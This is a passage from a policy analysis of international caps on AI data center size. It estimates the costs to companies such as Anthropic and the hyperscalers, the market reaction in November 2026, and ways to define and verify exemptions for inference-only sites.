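| Power contracts | Continue | Owner may still owe payments for power reserved for later phases | Owner has to sell the surplus power or pay to end the contract |
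| Turbine orders | Continue | Owner needs another site or buyer for undelivered turbines | Same, and installed turbines are useful only if they can supply the grid |
| Loans | Continue, perhaps with less risk | Lenders may refuse to fund later phases | Lenders lose part of their security and may demand repayment |

Full grandfathering could mean that a cap costs almost nothing in its first few years, as the Dutch permits suggest. All the planned sites in Epoch AI's database are already under construction, so an exemption that included unfinished projects would cover all 35.7 GW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If governments took two years to negotiate a treaty, a company could plan and finish a gigawatt campus before the treaty took effect.

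A freeze would matter most to owners of half-finished campuses. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has 1,037 MW of a planned 1,925 MW, so Amazon would have to place the remaining 888 MW elsewhere. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that expansion would cost $34 billion, but Amazon hasn't spent most of the money yet and could put it into other sites. It would lose anything it had already spent on substations, cables and land clearing for the later phases, and it would also bear the cost of the delay.

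Turbines might keep much of their value under a freeze, because new ones take about three years to arrive and other buyers may pay to get one sooner. But a large turbine is too big for a 50 MW site, so the buyer would probably have to be a power company. If a worldwide freeze led dozens of developers to sell at once, they would get lower prices.

A freeze measured in megawatts, unlike one measured in H100-equivalents, would also leave room for computing capacity to grow. Judging by two sites in the database, replacing H100s with B300s gives about 1.7 times as much computing from the same power.

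Forcing data centers to shrink quickly is by far the most expensive option. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene costs $31.2 billion, with about $21.5 billion for computing equipment and $9.7 billion for the site. The campus needs about 1,150 MW with cooling, so a 200 MW cap would close 83% of it and strand roughly $8 billion of buildings and utility works.

The chips could move, but if no other site was ready for them, the owner would lose about $1.7 billion of rent a month, even at the H100 price. After five months, the lost rent would exceed the loss on the buildings. With two years' notice, the owner could build the smaller sites first and move the chips in stages. If the law allowed about five years, roughly the life of the chips, the owner could stop replacing old chips at the big site and would lose mainly the buildings and power supply.

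Interest makes a delay more costly for companies that borrow. Broadcom, which supplies chips for Anthropic, may provide up to $42 billion of financing through notes whose 9% interest compounds instead of being due in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic drew the full amount and the chips then stood idle for a year, the debt would grow by about $3.8 billion.

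### What company accounts show about exposure

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give the most detailed view of an inference provider's exposure. On November 2 it reported $895.4 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due within a year and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

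If a cap stopped Anthropic's suppliers from building, the company would lose less than the roughly $900 billion it has committed to spend. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the original total is in contracts that can be terminated or that depend on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. If a cap kept a supplier from getting a permit, Anthropic could presumably avoid at least some of these payments, but it would also go without the computing capacity.

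Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses their services, with some contractual exceptions. Both suppliers have many data centers and could probably meet their obligations from other sites, so a limit on site size alone wouldn't leave Anthropic paying for computing it couldn't use. The contracts would hurt Anthropic in this way if a treaty also restricted what it could run.

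Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of what happens to an inference provider when long-term capacity isn't ready. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing. Its operating loss that quarter was $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company's filing, which states that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year deals.

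Anthropic mainly blames short-term computing for the loss, but it also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for an employee donation program, which is more than the entire change in its result. The adjusted operating margin is a better guide because it excludes those charges. It fell from 19% to 15%, or about $680 million on the quarter's revenue of $17 billion. The company attributes most of this fall to the more expensive computing.

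The cost of splitting sites looks smaller by comparison. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing costs at $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or 48% of revenue. If all of that computing had come from gigawatt campuses split into smaller sites, and Anthropic had passed none of the extra cost on to customers, the quarter's $974 million operating profit would have changed as follows.

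| Split into | Rise in computing cost | Extra cost in the quarter | Share of operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW sites | 0.8% | $45 million | 5% |
| 50 MW sites | 2.5% | $140 million | 14% |
| 5 MW sites | 10% | $560 million | 57% |

Hyperscalers spend more, but they can also absorb larger added costs. Quartz (2026) reports secondhand that capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft totaled $413 billion in 2025, with $600 to $700 billion projected for 2026. By the earlier estimates, splitting a campus raises its capital cost by about 1% for 200 MW sites, 3.5% for 50 MW sites and 11% for 5 MW sites. Applied to $650 billion, the midpoint of the 2026 projection, those percentages would add $7 billion, $23 billion and $70 billion. These figures are too high because much of the spending goes to other things or to sites well below a gigawatt. Even so, $23 billion is only about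 a tenth of the projected increase in the four companies' spending from 2025 to 2026.

### Who pays and who might gain

If every new site costs more to run, the price of computing eventually has to rise enough to cover the higher cost, or companies will stop building. Customers then pay most of the bill. An owner with an exempt site gets the higher price without the higher cost. For a company that owns E gigawatts of exempt capacity and builds N gigawatts of new capacity,

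change in yearly profit = (E + N) × price rise − N × cost rise

with both rises measured in dollars per gigawatt a year. If the price rises by exactly as much as the cost, the new sites break even and the gain is E times the price rise. Under a 50 MW cap, each exempt gigawatt would earn about $216 million more a year. For the 15.7 GW that Epoch AI tracks, that would be up to $3.4 billion a year, and under a 5 MW cap up to $13.5 billion.

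A shortage could be worth much more to them. If slow replacement of large sites pushed the H100 price up by 10%, each exempt gigawatt would bring in an extra $1.8 billion a year. The extra revenue would last only until enough small sites opened, but under a low cap that could take years. Competitors with no existing sites would be at a clear disadvantage, so hyperscalers might well support a cap with full grandfathering.

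Who receives the gain depends on the contracts. If Anthropic's contracts lock in prices for years, it keeps paying the old price while its competitors pay the higher one, so a large tenant could profit from scarcity as much as a landlord. Its Colossus contract gives it less protection because either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could threaten to rent the chips to someone else.

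Many smaller cloud companies rely on debt and a few big customers, so a year's delay could bankrupt a company that would otherwise be profitable. But some of their sites are small enough to fall under a 50 MW cap. CoreWeave's site in Dalton, Georgia, has 28 MW of IT power, and its site in Norway has 42 MW. Such a cap could help a company that already runs sites of this size, provided its lenders keep financing it.

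Landlords and power developers whose whole business depends on one huge campus have the most to lose. Anthropic plans to lease dedicated data centers for which its partners secure the land, power and buildings, so a cap might leave those partners with a site they couldn't fill. Inference providers that rent computing month by month would also lose, because they would pay higher prices from the start. They could pass some of the increase on to customers, but in its filing Anthropic attributes a $600 million reduction in revenue between the second and third quarters to lower prices and discounts, which suggests that raising prices wouldn't be easy.

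### The fall in AI shares on November 5

In November 2026, investors may have priced in slower data center construction. Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, and most of the 41 local ballot measures on slowing data center construction passed (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). Ohio alone had 21 of these measures and already had 125 local moratoriums (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

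Two days after the vote, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, linked the fall to fears that the result could stall AI construction. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026).

| Type of company | Fall in share price on November 5 |
|---|---|
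| Chip designers | Nvidia 9%, AMD 17% |
| Smaller clouds | CoreWeave 10%, Nebius 15% |
| Data center operators | Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, each more than 14% |
| Power companies and suppliers | GE Vernova 7.4%, Constellation Energy 2.5% |
| Hyperscalers | Amazon 2.2%, Alphabet 2.2%, Microsoft 3.6% |

The order of the share price falls fits the argument about who bears the cost. Hyperscalers fell less than the market as a whole, while smaller clouds fell two to three times as much. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record of about 12.7% of the insured amount per year. The day before, some of the biggest technology companies rose while CoreWeave and several power suppliers fell sharply. Investors may have expected the biggest companies to save money or gain from scarcity, but those companies also have large businesses that don't depend on new data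 centers.

Too much else happened at once for these falls to yield an estimate. Interest rates had risen since late summer, which made it harder for indebted cloud companies to raise money, and investors already doubted that AI spending would pay off. CoreWeave and Nebius had lost half or more of their value since October 6, so a large part of their decline came before the election. Qualcomm and Arm reported weak earnings. Asian markets fell overnight, oil prices rebounded, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of projects by Nebius and two other companies.

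The timing also makes it unclear whether the election result caused the fall in AI shares. The result was known on Wednesday, when the Dow Jones index rose 3%, but most of the fall came on Thursday. Investors may have needed a day to think through the result, or they may have been reacting to something else.

Economists usually isolate the effect of an event by subtracting the share's normal response to the wider market:

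unexplained change = actual change − sensitivity × market change

If CoreWeave's shares normally move twice as much as the S&P 500, a 4.4% fall in the index would normally come with an 8.8% fall in the shares, which leaves only 1.2 points of the 10% unexplained. If they normally move one for one with the index, 5.6 points are unexplained. But AI companies make up a large part of the index, so it fell partly because of the data center news. Subtracting the index's movement therefore removes some of the effect the method is supposed to measure.

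UBS estimated that pauses could put around 30% of the American data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports an estimate by the analyst Dan Ives that at least 10% of 800 to 1,000 planned American sites will be lost. News reports don't explain how either estimate was made, and UBS's "at risk" could mean a short delay or cancellation.

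Even a perfect measurement would apply to a different policy from a cap on facility size. Investors feared that American states and towns would stop data centers altogether, which would reduce chip sales, and chip designers' shares were among those that fell the most. Such a cap, with no limit on total capacity, would let Nvidia sell about as many chips as before if companies could find enough smaller sites. In November, companies could also respond by building abroad, which would not avoid a worldwide cap. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the United States.

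In the week to November 28, rental prices rose for the H100, H200 and B200 chips despite the fall in share prices, and fell only for the B300. A single week's prices could easily be noise, but they give no sign that customers wanted less computing. The owners of working chips may therefore have been losing market value while their chips earned more.

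## Whether exempting inference-only sites would keep the business viable

Governments could reduce the costs of a facility cap by exempting sites that only run finished models. The case for an exemption is that inference earns most of the revenue, inspectors can distinguish it from training, companies can separate the two cheaply, and the exempt sites can cover their own costs. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the financial claims better than the claims about separating inference from training. At caps of 50 MW and above, a company could lose more by moving all its serving to exempt sites than by splitting its campuses.

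### What counts as inference-only

The simplest definition of an inference-only site is one where no chip ever changes a model's parameters. The site only uses models trained elsewhere to answer prompts. The condition has to cover every chip at all times, or the label would mean little.

A stricter definition also bars the company from using the site's output to develop other models. Both definitions allow ordinary customer requests, but they differ on several common kinds of work.

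| Work at the site | Simple definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Checking requests for misuse | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-tuning a model for a customer | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Writing training data | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning | Allowed if the parameters change elsewhere | Not allowed |
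| Agents that do the company's own AI research | Allowed | Not allowed |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, for example on a law firm's documents. Excluding it from the exemption would do the business little harm because the jobs are small. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹ in total. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 30 hours, which costs around $80. The company can do this at a capped site and send the result to the exempt one. Only a 16-chip cap would interfere, because a trillion-parameter model barely fits on 16 H100s even when it isn't being trained.

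Generating training data is harder to classify, because the chips do the same work as when they serve a customer. Some customers' conversations also become training data. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they use their computing. In one of their illustrative breakdowns, 21% of a company's computing serves customers, and about a tenth of that work feeds back into training. A definition of "inference-only" that allowed none of a site's work to feed into training would disqualify almost any site that serves a popular chatbot.

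In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the company adjusts the model's parameters to favour what worked. Making the attempts is inference and can take up much of the computing. Dean and Larsen count it as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and Epoch AI notes that it converts computing into capability at a different rate from ordinary training. The simple definition would therefore leave an important part of model development outside the cap.

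Research agents raise the same problem. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work took up about 12% of its research computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure may include the experiments the agents launched, not just the computing used to run the agents.

A law meant to slow the development of new models probably needs the strict definition, with an allowance of perhaps a few percent for customers' conversations. But an inspector can't tell what a computation is for by looking at the chip.

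### How the leading companies divide their computing

AI developers earn nearly all their revenue by running models for customers, but they often use most of their computing for research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training in 2025, and a larger share in 2024. At Anthropic, serving customers accounted for less than a third of computing costs in the first half of 2026 (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). The table combines these figures with the spending totals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

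| Company and period | Computing bill | Share spent on serving customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 26% | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about 50% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | about 40% | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | less than 33% | Downing |

These shares can change quickly. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic shows a steady trend in how it divides that spending.

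Most research computing doesn't go to the giant training runs that a cap targets. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two being Chinese developers. Much of the rest is experiments, many of which would probably fit on a 50 MW site.

Cloud companies depend less on inference because they rent out chips for both training and inference. Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that more than half of CoreWeave's fleet now serves inference, so up to half might not qualify for an exemption. Some of the largest sites also mix the two. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's 300 MW at Colossus as capacity for both training and inference. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Colossus II was training the company's Grok 5 model while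 SpaceX also rented out capacity there. Neither site would qualify today unless its training moved elsewhere.

Serving customers pays for itself at current prices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's first-half revenue as $16.3 billion. If less than a third of that $8.945 billion went to serving customers, each dollar spent on serving brought in more than $5.40. The margin was much thinner in 2025. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's revenue that year at $4.5 billion and its spending on inference computing at $2.7 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion, or about $1.60 for each dollar spent on serving.

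Both companies report profits with and without training costs, but SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that training is part of the cost of the product and should not be left out. That is right for a company that has to replace its models every few months to keep its customers. It matters much more for how long an exempt site can cover its own costs than for whether it can cover them at all.

### Four ways to enforce an exemption

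An exemption needs some way to check that a site only runs models. The cost estimates below are for Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site, which costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. They don't include the cost of not being able to use the chips for research.

The cheapest version of the exemption would have the owner declare how the site is used and admit inspectors. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centers, count chips and install cameras, and they think governments could start doing this immediately. A resident team of 30 people at $250,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year, so the total might be $10 million, or 0.1% of the site's cost. But cameras can't show what the chips are computing, only whether they are still there, so the evidence for the declared use would be the company's records, backed up by interviews and whistleblowers.

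Governments could also monitor the workloads. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies could probably tell large-scale training from inference using billing and technical data they mostly already hold. Without access to a customer's code and data, the companies could not establish finer details, such as which data the customer trains on. The methods available in 2024 might therefore have been enough for the simple definition, but not for the strict one. Heim and colleagues also warned that customers might find ways to evade classification. When a company such as Google runs its own models in its own data centers, someone outside the company has to check the workloads.

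Dean and Larsen want the developers to keep the missing records. Each entry in a company's log would list the chips used, who ordered the work, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. An outside auditor would check the totals. Dean and Larsen think their basic version would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That is still a large error for a facility cap, because 6% of a gigawatt is 60 MW, more than an entire site could use under a 50 MW cap.

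Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could rerun a sample of the declared work. Rerunning 1% would cost about $85 million a year, and staff might bring the total to $100 million, or 1.2%. The work would have to be rerun in a data center that all the parties trust, which they call a tall order. Customers whose contracts forbid the provider from keeping their text might also object, so Dean and Larsen would log only token counts for them. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's existing plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data and to track how it allocates computing, so the extra work may be modest for Anthropic.

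Another approach is to slow the links between serving units, such as the 128-chip groups in Scher and Thiergart's example. This requires physical access and minor changes to existing technology, but no access to anyone's code, so it protects trade secrets better than monitoring does. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, a group produces about 4 megabits of text a second, so a one-gigabit-per-second link would have more than 200 times the capacity needed. Loading a new copy of DeepSeek-R1 at 8-bit precision over that link would take an hour and a half, which is tolerable for a model that stays in service for months. Moving one long conversation of 27 gigabytes to another group would take over three minutes, so each user would have to stay with one group.

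Costs could rise or fall. Networking inside the site costs about $0.7 billion a year, and a company that saved a quarter of that would cut its total cost by 2%. If the groups were too small for the company's most efficient serving units and it lost 5% of its output, its cost per token would rise by about 5%. Advances in distributed training may weaken the protection over time.

The most expensive design is probably hardware that can only run models. Scher and Thiergart say work on inference-only chips needs to start early, and they expect most of the methods they review to take years of research. A 10% premium on servers would add 6% to a site's total cost, or about $0.5 billion a year. Existing chips wouldn't qualify, and owners couldn't resell the new ones to anyone who wanted to train models. An alternative is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each existing chip to control which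 other chips it can exchange data with. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for retrofitting in under two years. Each $310 spent per chip would add 1% to the price of an H100.

| Design | What it requires | Rough change in yearly cost | When it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared use with inspection | Visits, cameras, chip counts, company records | +0.1% | Immediately |
| Monitoring of workloads | Detailed logs, outside auditors, rerunning of samples | +1.2% | Logs soon, trusted rerunning later |
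| Slower links | Changes to the network, physical checks | −2% to +5% | Fairly soon |
| Inference-only hardware | New chips | +6% if servers cost 10% more | After years of research |

All the percentages depend on assumed staffing, sampling rates and price premiums. No design fully prevents misuse of an exempt site, especially by a determined government.

### What companies lose if serving chips can't do research

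Demand for AI services falls at night, and a company that also does research can use the spare chips for it. DeepSeek described doing this in its statement of early 2025. It used all its servers for inference when daytime load was high, then moved some to research and training at night. The reproductions of the statement by Atlas Cloud and in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) agree on the counts for one day in February: 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average. If the chips had been allowed to do nothing but serve those users, then

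idle share = 1 − average ÷ peak = 1 − 226.75 ÷ 278 = 18.4%

On average, 51 servers, or 410 chips, would have been idle. Paying for them would raise the daily cost of serving by 23%, from $87,072 to $106,752, which is about 64 cents per million output tokens.

For comparison, splitting a one-gigawatt campus into 5 MW sites adds about 10% to costs. An exemption that required a company to keep its serving chips out of research could therefore cost the company more than the cap itself. Anthropic could afford this, since a 23% rise in its serving costs in the first half of 2026 would have added at most $0.7 billion, or 4% of revenue.

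DeepSeek may be an extreme case, because its figures cover a single day and its users seem to sleep at roughly the same time. In the chatbot traffic that Xia and colleagues studied, total load across five regions varied by a factor of only 1.3. If load moved evenly between its lowest and highest levels, a company would need about 13% more chip-hours than it used in order to cover the peak.

A provider that does no research of its own would lose nothing if its sites were limited to inference, because it already has to find another use for its chips at night. Even Anthropic can't freely move all its serving capacity to research, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run part of it to sell Claude to their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that this part was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total computing in 2025, which would be about a quarter of its inference.

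Batch inference, usually sold at half price, is the obvious substitute. If batch work filled all of DeepSeek's idle hours at half the normal revenue per chip-hour, the normal price p would have to satisfy

226.75 × p + 51.25 × p ÷ 2 = 278 × cost

so p would be about 10% above cost, instead of 23%. Batch users also don't mind slow writing, which allows larger batches. If that let each chip produce 1.5 times as many tokens, the penalty would fall to about 5%.

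The company would need enough batch customers to buy 23% as many chip-hours as its ordinary users. That seems possible at the moment, because token demand appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026). But some batch customers would be people who now pay full price. If every exempt site sold its spare overnight capacity this way, the sites might also have to offer a larger discount.

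A company could better avoid this problem by serving its steady, round-the-clock load from exempt sites and its daytime peak from capped sites. Capped sites can do any kind of work, so they would switch to research at night. If DeepSeek's load fell as far below the average as it rose above it, DeepSeek needed about 175 servers in the quietest hours, or 63% of the number it needed at the peak. Only the other 37% would have to be at capped sites.

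| Cap | Split all serving sites | All serving at exempt sites, idle at night | Same, with half-price batch work | Steady load at exempt sites, the rest at capped sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | Not practical | 23% | 10% | Not practical |
| 5 MW | 10% | 23% | 10% | 3.7% |
| 50 MW | 2.5% | 23% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 200 MW | 0.8% | 23% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 1 GW | None for a one-gigawatt campus | 23% | 10% | None |

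The table's figures for the rise in serving cost exclude the cost of enforcement. With a 50 MW cap, the mixed arrangement saves 1.6 percentage points compared with splitting everything, but inspection or monitoring could cancel up to half of that saving. With a 200 MW cap, they could cancel all of it. The exemption is worth more to a company that already owns a huge campus and would otherwise have to close part of it, though grandfathering would protect that company too.

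The 16-chip cap is the exception because, without an exemption, the industry could hardly serve large models at all. An exemption would then be worthwhile even if it raised costs by 23%.

A rule could avoid the problem by counting chip-hours instead of classifying sites. In another of Dean and Larsen's examples, research that makes models more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. DeepSeek could keep its night shift under such a rule as long as its total stayed within the limit. But the rule would no longer limit the size of sites, and it would depend entirely on monitoring.

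### The objection that most chips would be exempt

An exemption for inference could leave most of the world's AI computing outside the cap. Activant Capital estimates that inference makes up roughly two-thirds of all AI computing, up from a third in 2023. The firm has an interest in the growth of inference, but other figures support a similar conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If half to two-thirds of their share went to research and training, their research and training used less than about a third of the total.

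The exempt chips could also still be used for training under some of the designs. DeepSeek reassigned servers between serving and research every day, so a site that is inference-only by declaration could presumably switch to training just as fast. A government that left the agreement might have several gigawatts of chips ready for training.

Defenders of the exemption can reply that the cap is only supposed to limit training, but this works only if running models is harmless enough to ignore. Scher and Thiergart focus on the large training runs that create a model, but they expect that international rules may later have to cover inference and the training that follows those runs. If AI agents do a growing share of AI research, a large exempt site that ran them would speed up AI development without training any models itself.

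A more convincing reply is that the exemption can come with conditions. Requiring slow links or inference-only hardware would make the chips poorly suited to a large training run, and the time the owner needed to rewire or replace them would give other governments some warning. This reply doesn't apply to the cheapest design, in which inspectors only count chips and read records.

Governments could also refuse the exemption when the cap is high. At 50 MW and above, the exemption saves a provider at most 2.5% of its serving costs, which seems too little to justify giving up control of perhaps two-thirds of the world's capacity. The case for refusing is much weaker with a cap of 16 chips, where refusal would close down most of the existing business. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues allows large monitored sites to keep running existing models, so it needs no separate exemption.

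### Whether companies would keep funding new models

A limit on site size alone would not end investment in new models. Companies could run most of their experiments at capped sites and split large training runs across several of them, though these runs would be somewhat slower and less reliable. They would still have a strong reason to do so, because companies with better models take customers from competitors.

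The incentive would be weaker if a treaty also limited the total computing in a training run, because companies would then have to get more out of each run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements in training methods that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The computing needed to develop those that took significant resources doubled each year, but Barnett doubts that limits on computing alone would hold back such progress. Funding might therefore shift from huge training runs to the search for better methods.

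Companies could also spend more on inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that a developer can improve results either by training a model more or by using more computing for each answer. Because one can partly replace the other, a company that is free to choose should spend roughly similar amounts on both. A cap on training alone would push companies toward models that generate longer reasoning, which would make exempt sites more valuable and increase the share of computing outside the cap.

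### How long an exempt business could live on existing models

A company that stopped releasing new models would still have to compete on price. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that a fixed level of capability becomes 10 to 13 times cheaper each year. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) summarises research that found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than that of any other transformative technology in history.

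Suppose that sales volume stays constant and that the market price falls by a factor f each year relative to the company's own cost of serving. Revenue then covers serving costs for

months = 12 × ln(revenue ÷ serving cost) ÷ ln(f)

| Starting point | Revenue ÷ serving cost | Price falls 10-fold a year | Price halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 1.6 | 2 months | 8 months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 1.7 | 3 months | 9 months |
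| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 5.4 | 9 months | 29 months |

The tenfold column is close to a worst case, in which competitors keep improving while the company gets no cheaper chips or software. If its own costs fell as fast as its prices, its margin would last indefinitely. OpenAI could also cut its serving costs by limiting free use. However, the calculation leaves out staff costs, which were $1.7 billion at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

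A cap would be most dangerous to the companies it binds if their competitors were exempt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to its models falling behind those of competitors. Revenue still grew by almost half, but the slowdown came within a few months. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as an admission that the company will lose to its competitors unless AI speeds up its own development.

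Under a worldwide limit on training, prices should fall more slowly because much of the decline comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing. But the leading developers would lose their advantage as others reached the limit too. Once many companies could sell equally good models, competition would push prices toward the cost of serving them. Cloud companies can survive in such a market, but a developer that relies on high margins would become much less valuable.

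Long-term computing contracts may threaten the business more than the cost of serving does. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of computing while its customers can leave at any time. The $70.7 billion due within a year is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic sized those contracts for both research and serving. If research stopped and serving still needed less than a third of the chips, the company would have to find customers for the rest.

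Demand is growing so fast that developers might well find customers for their research chips. But if every leading developer switched those chips to inference at once, the computing available for inference could rise by up to half, and rental prices would probably fall. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz. That would cover its first year of commitments even without any revenue, but not a second year at the same rate.
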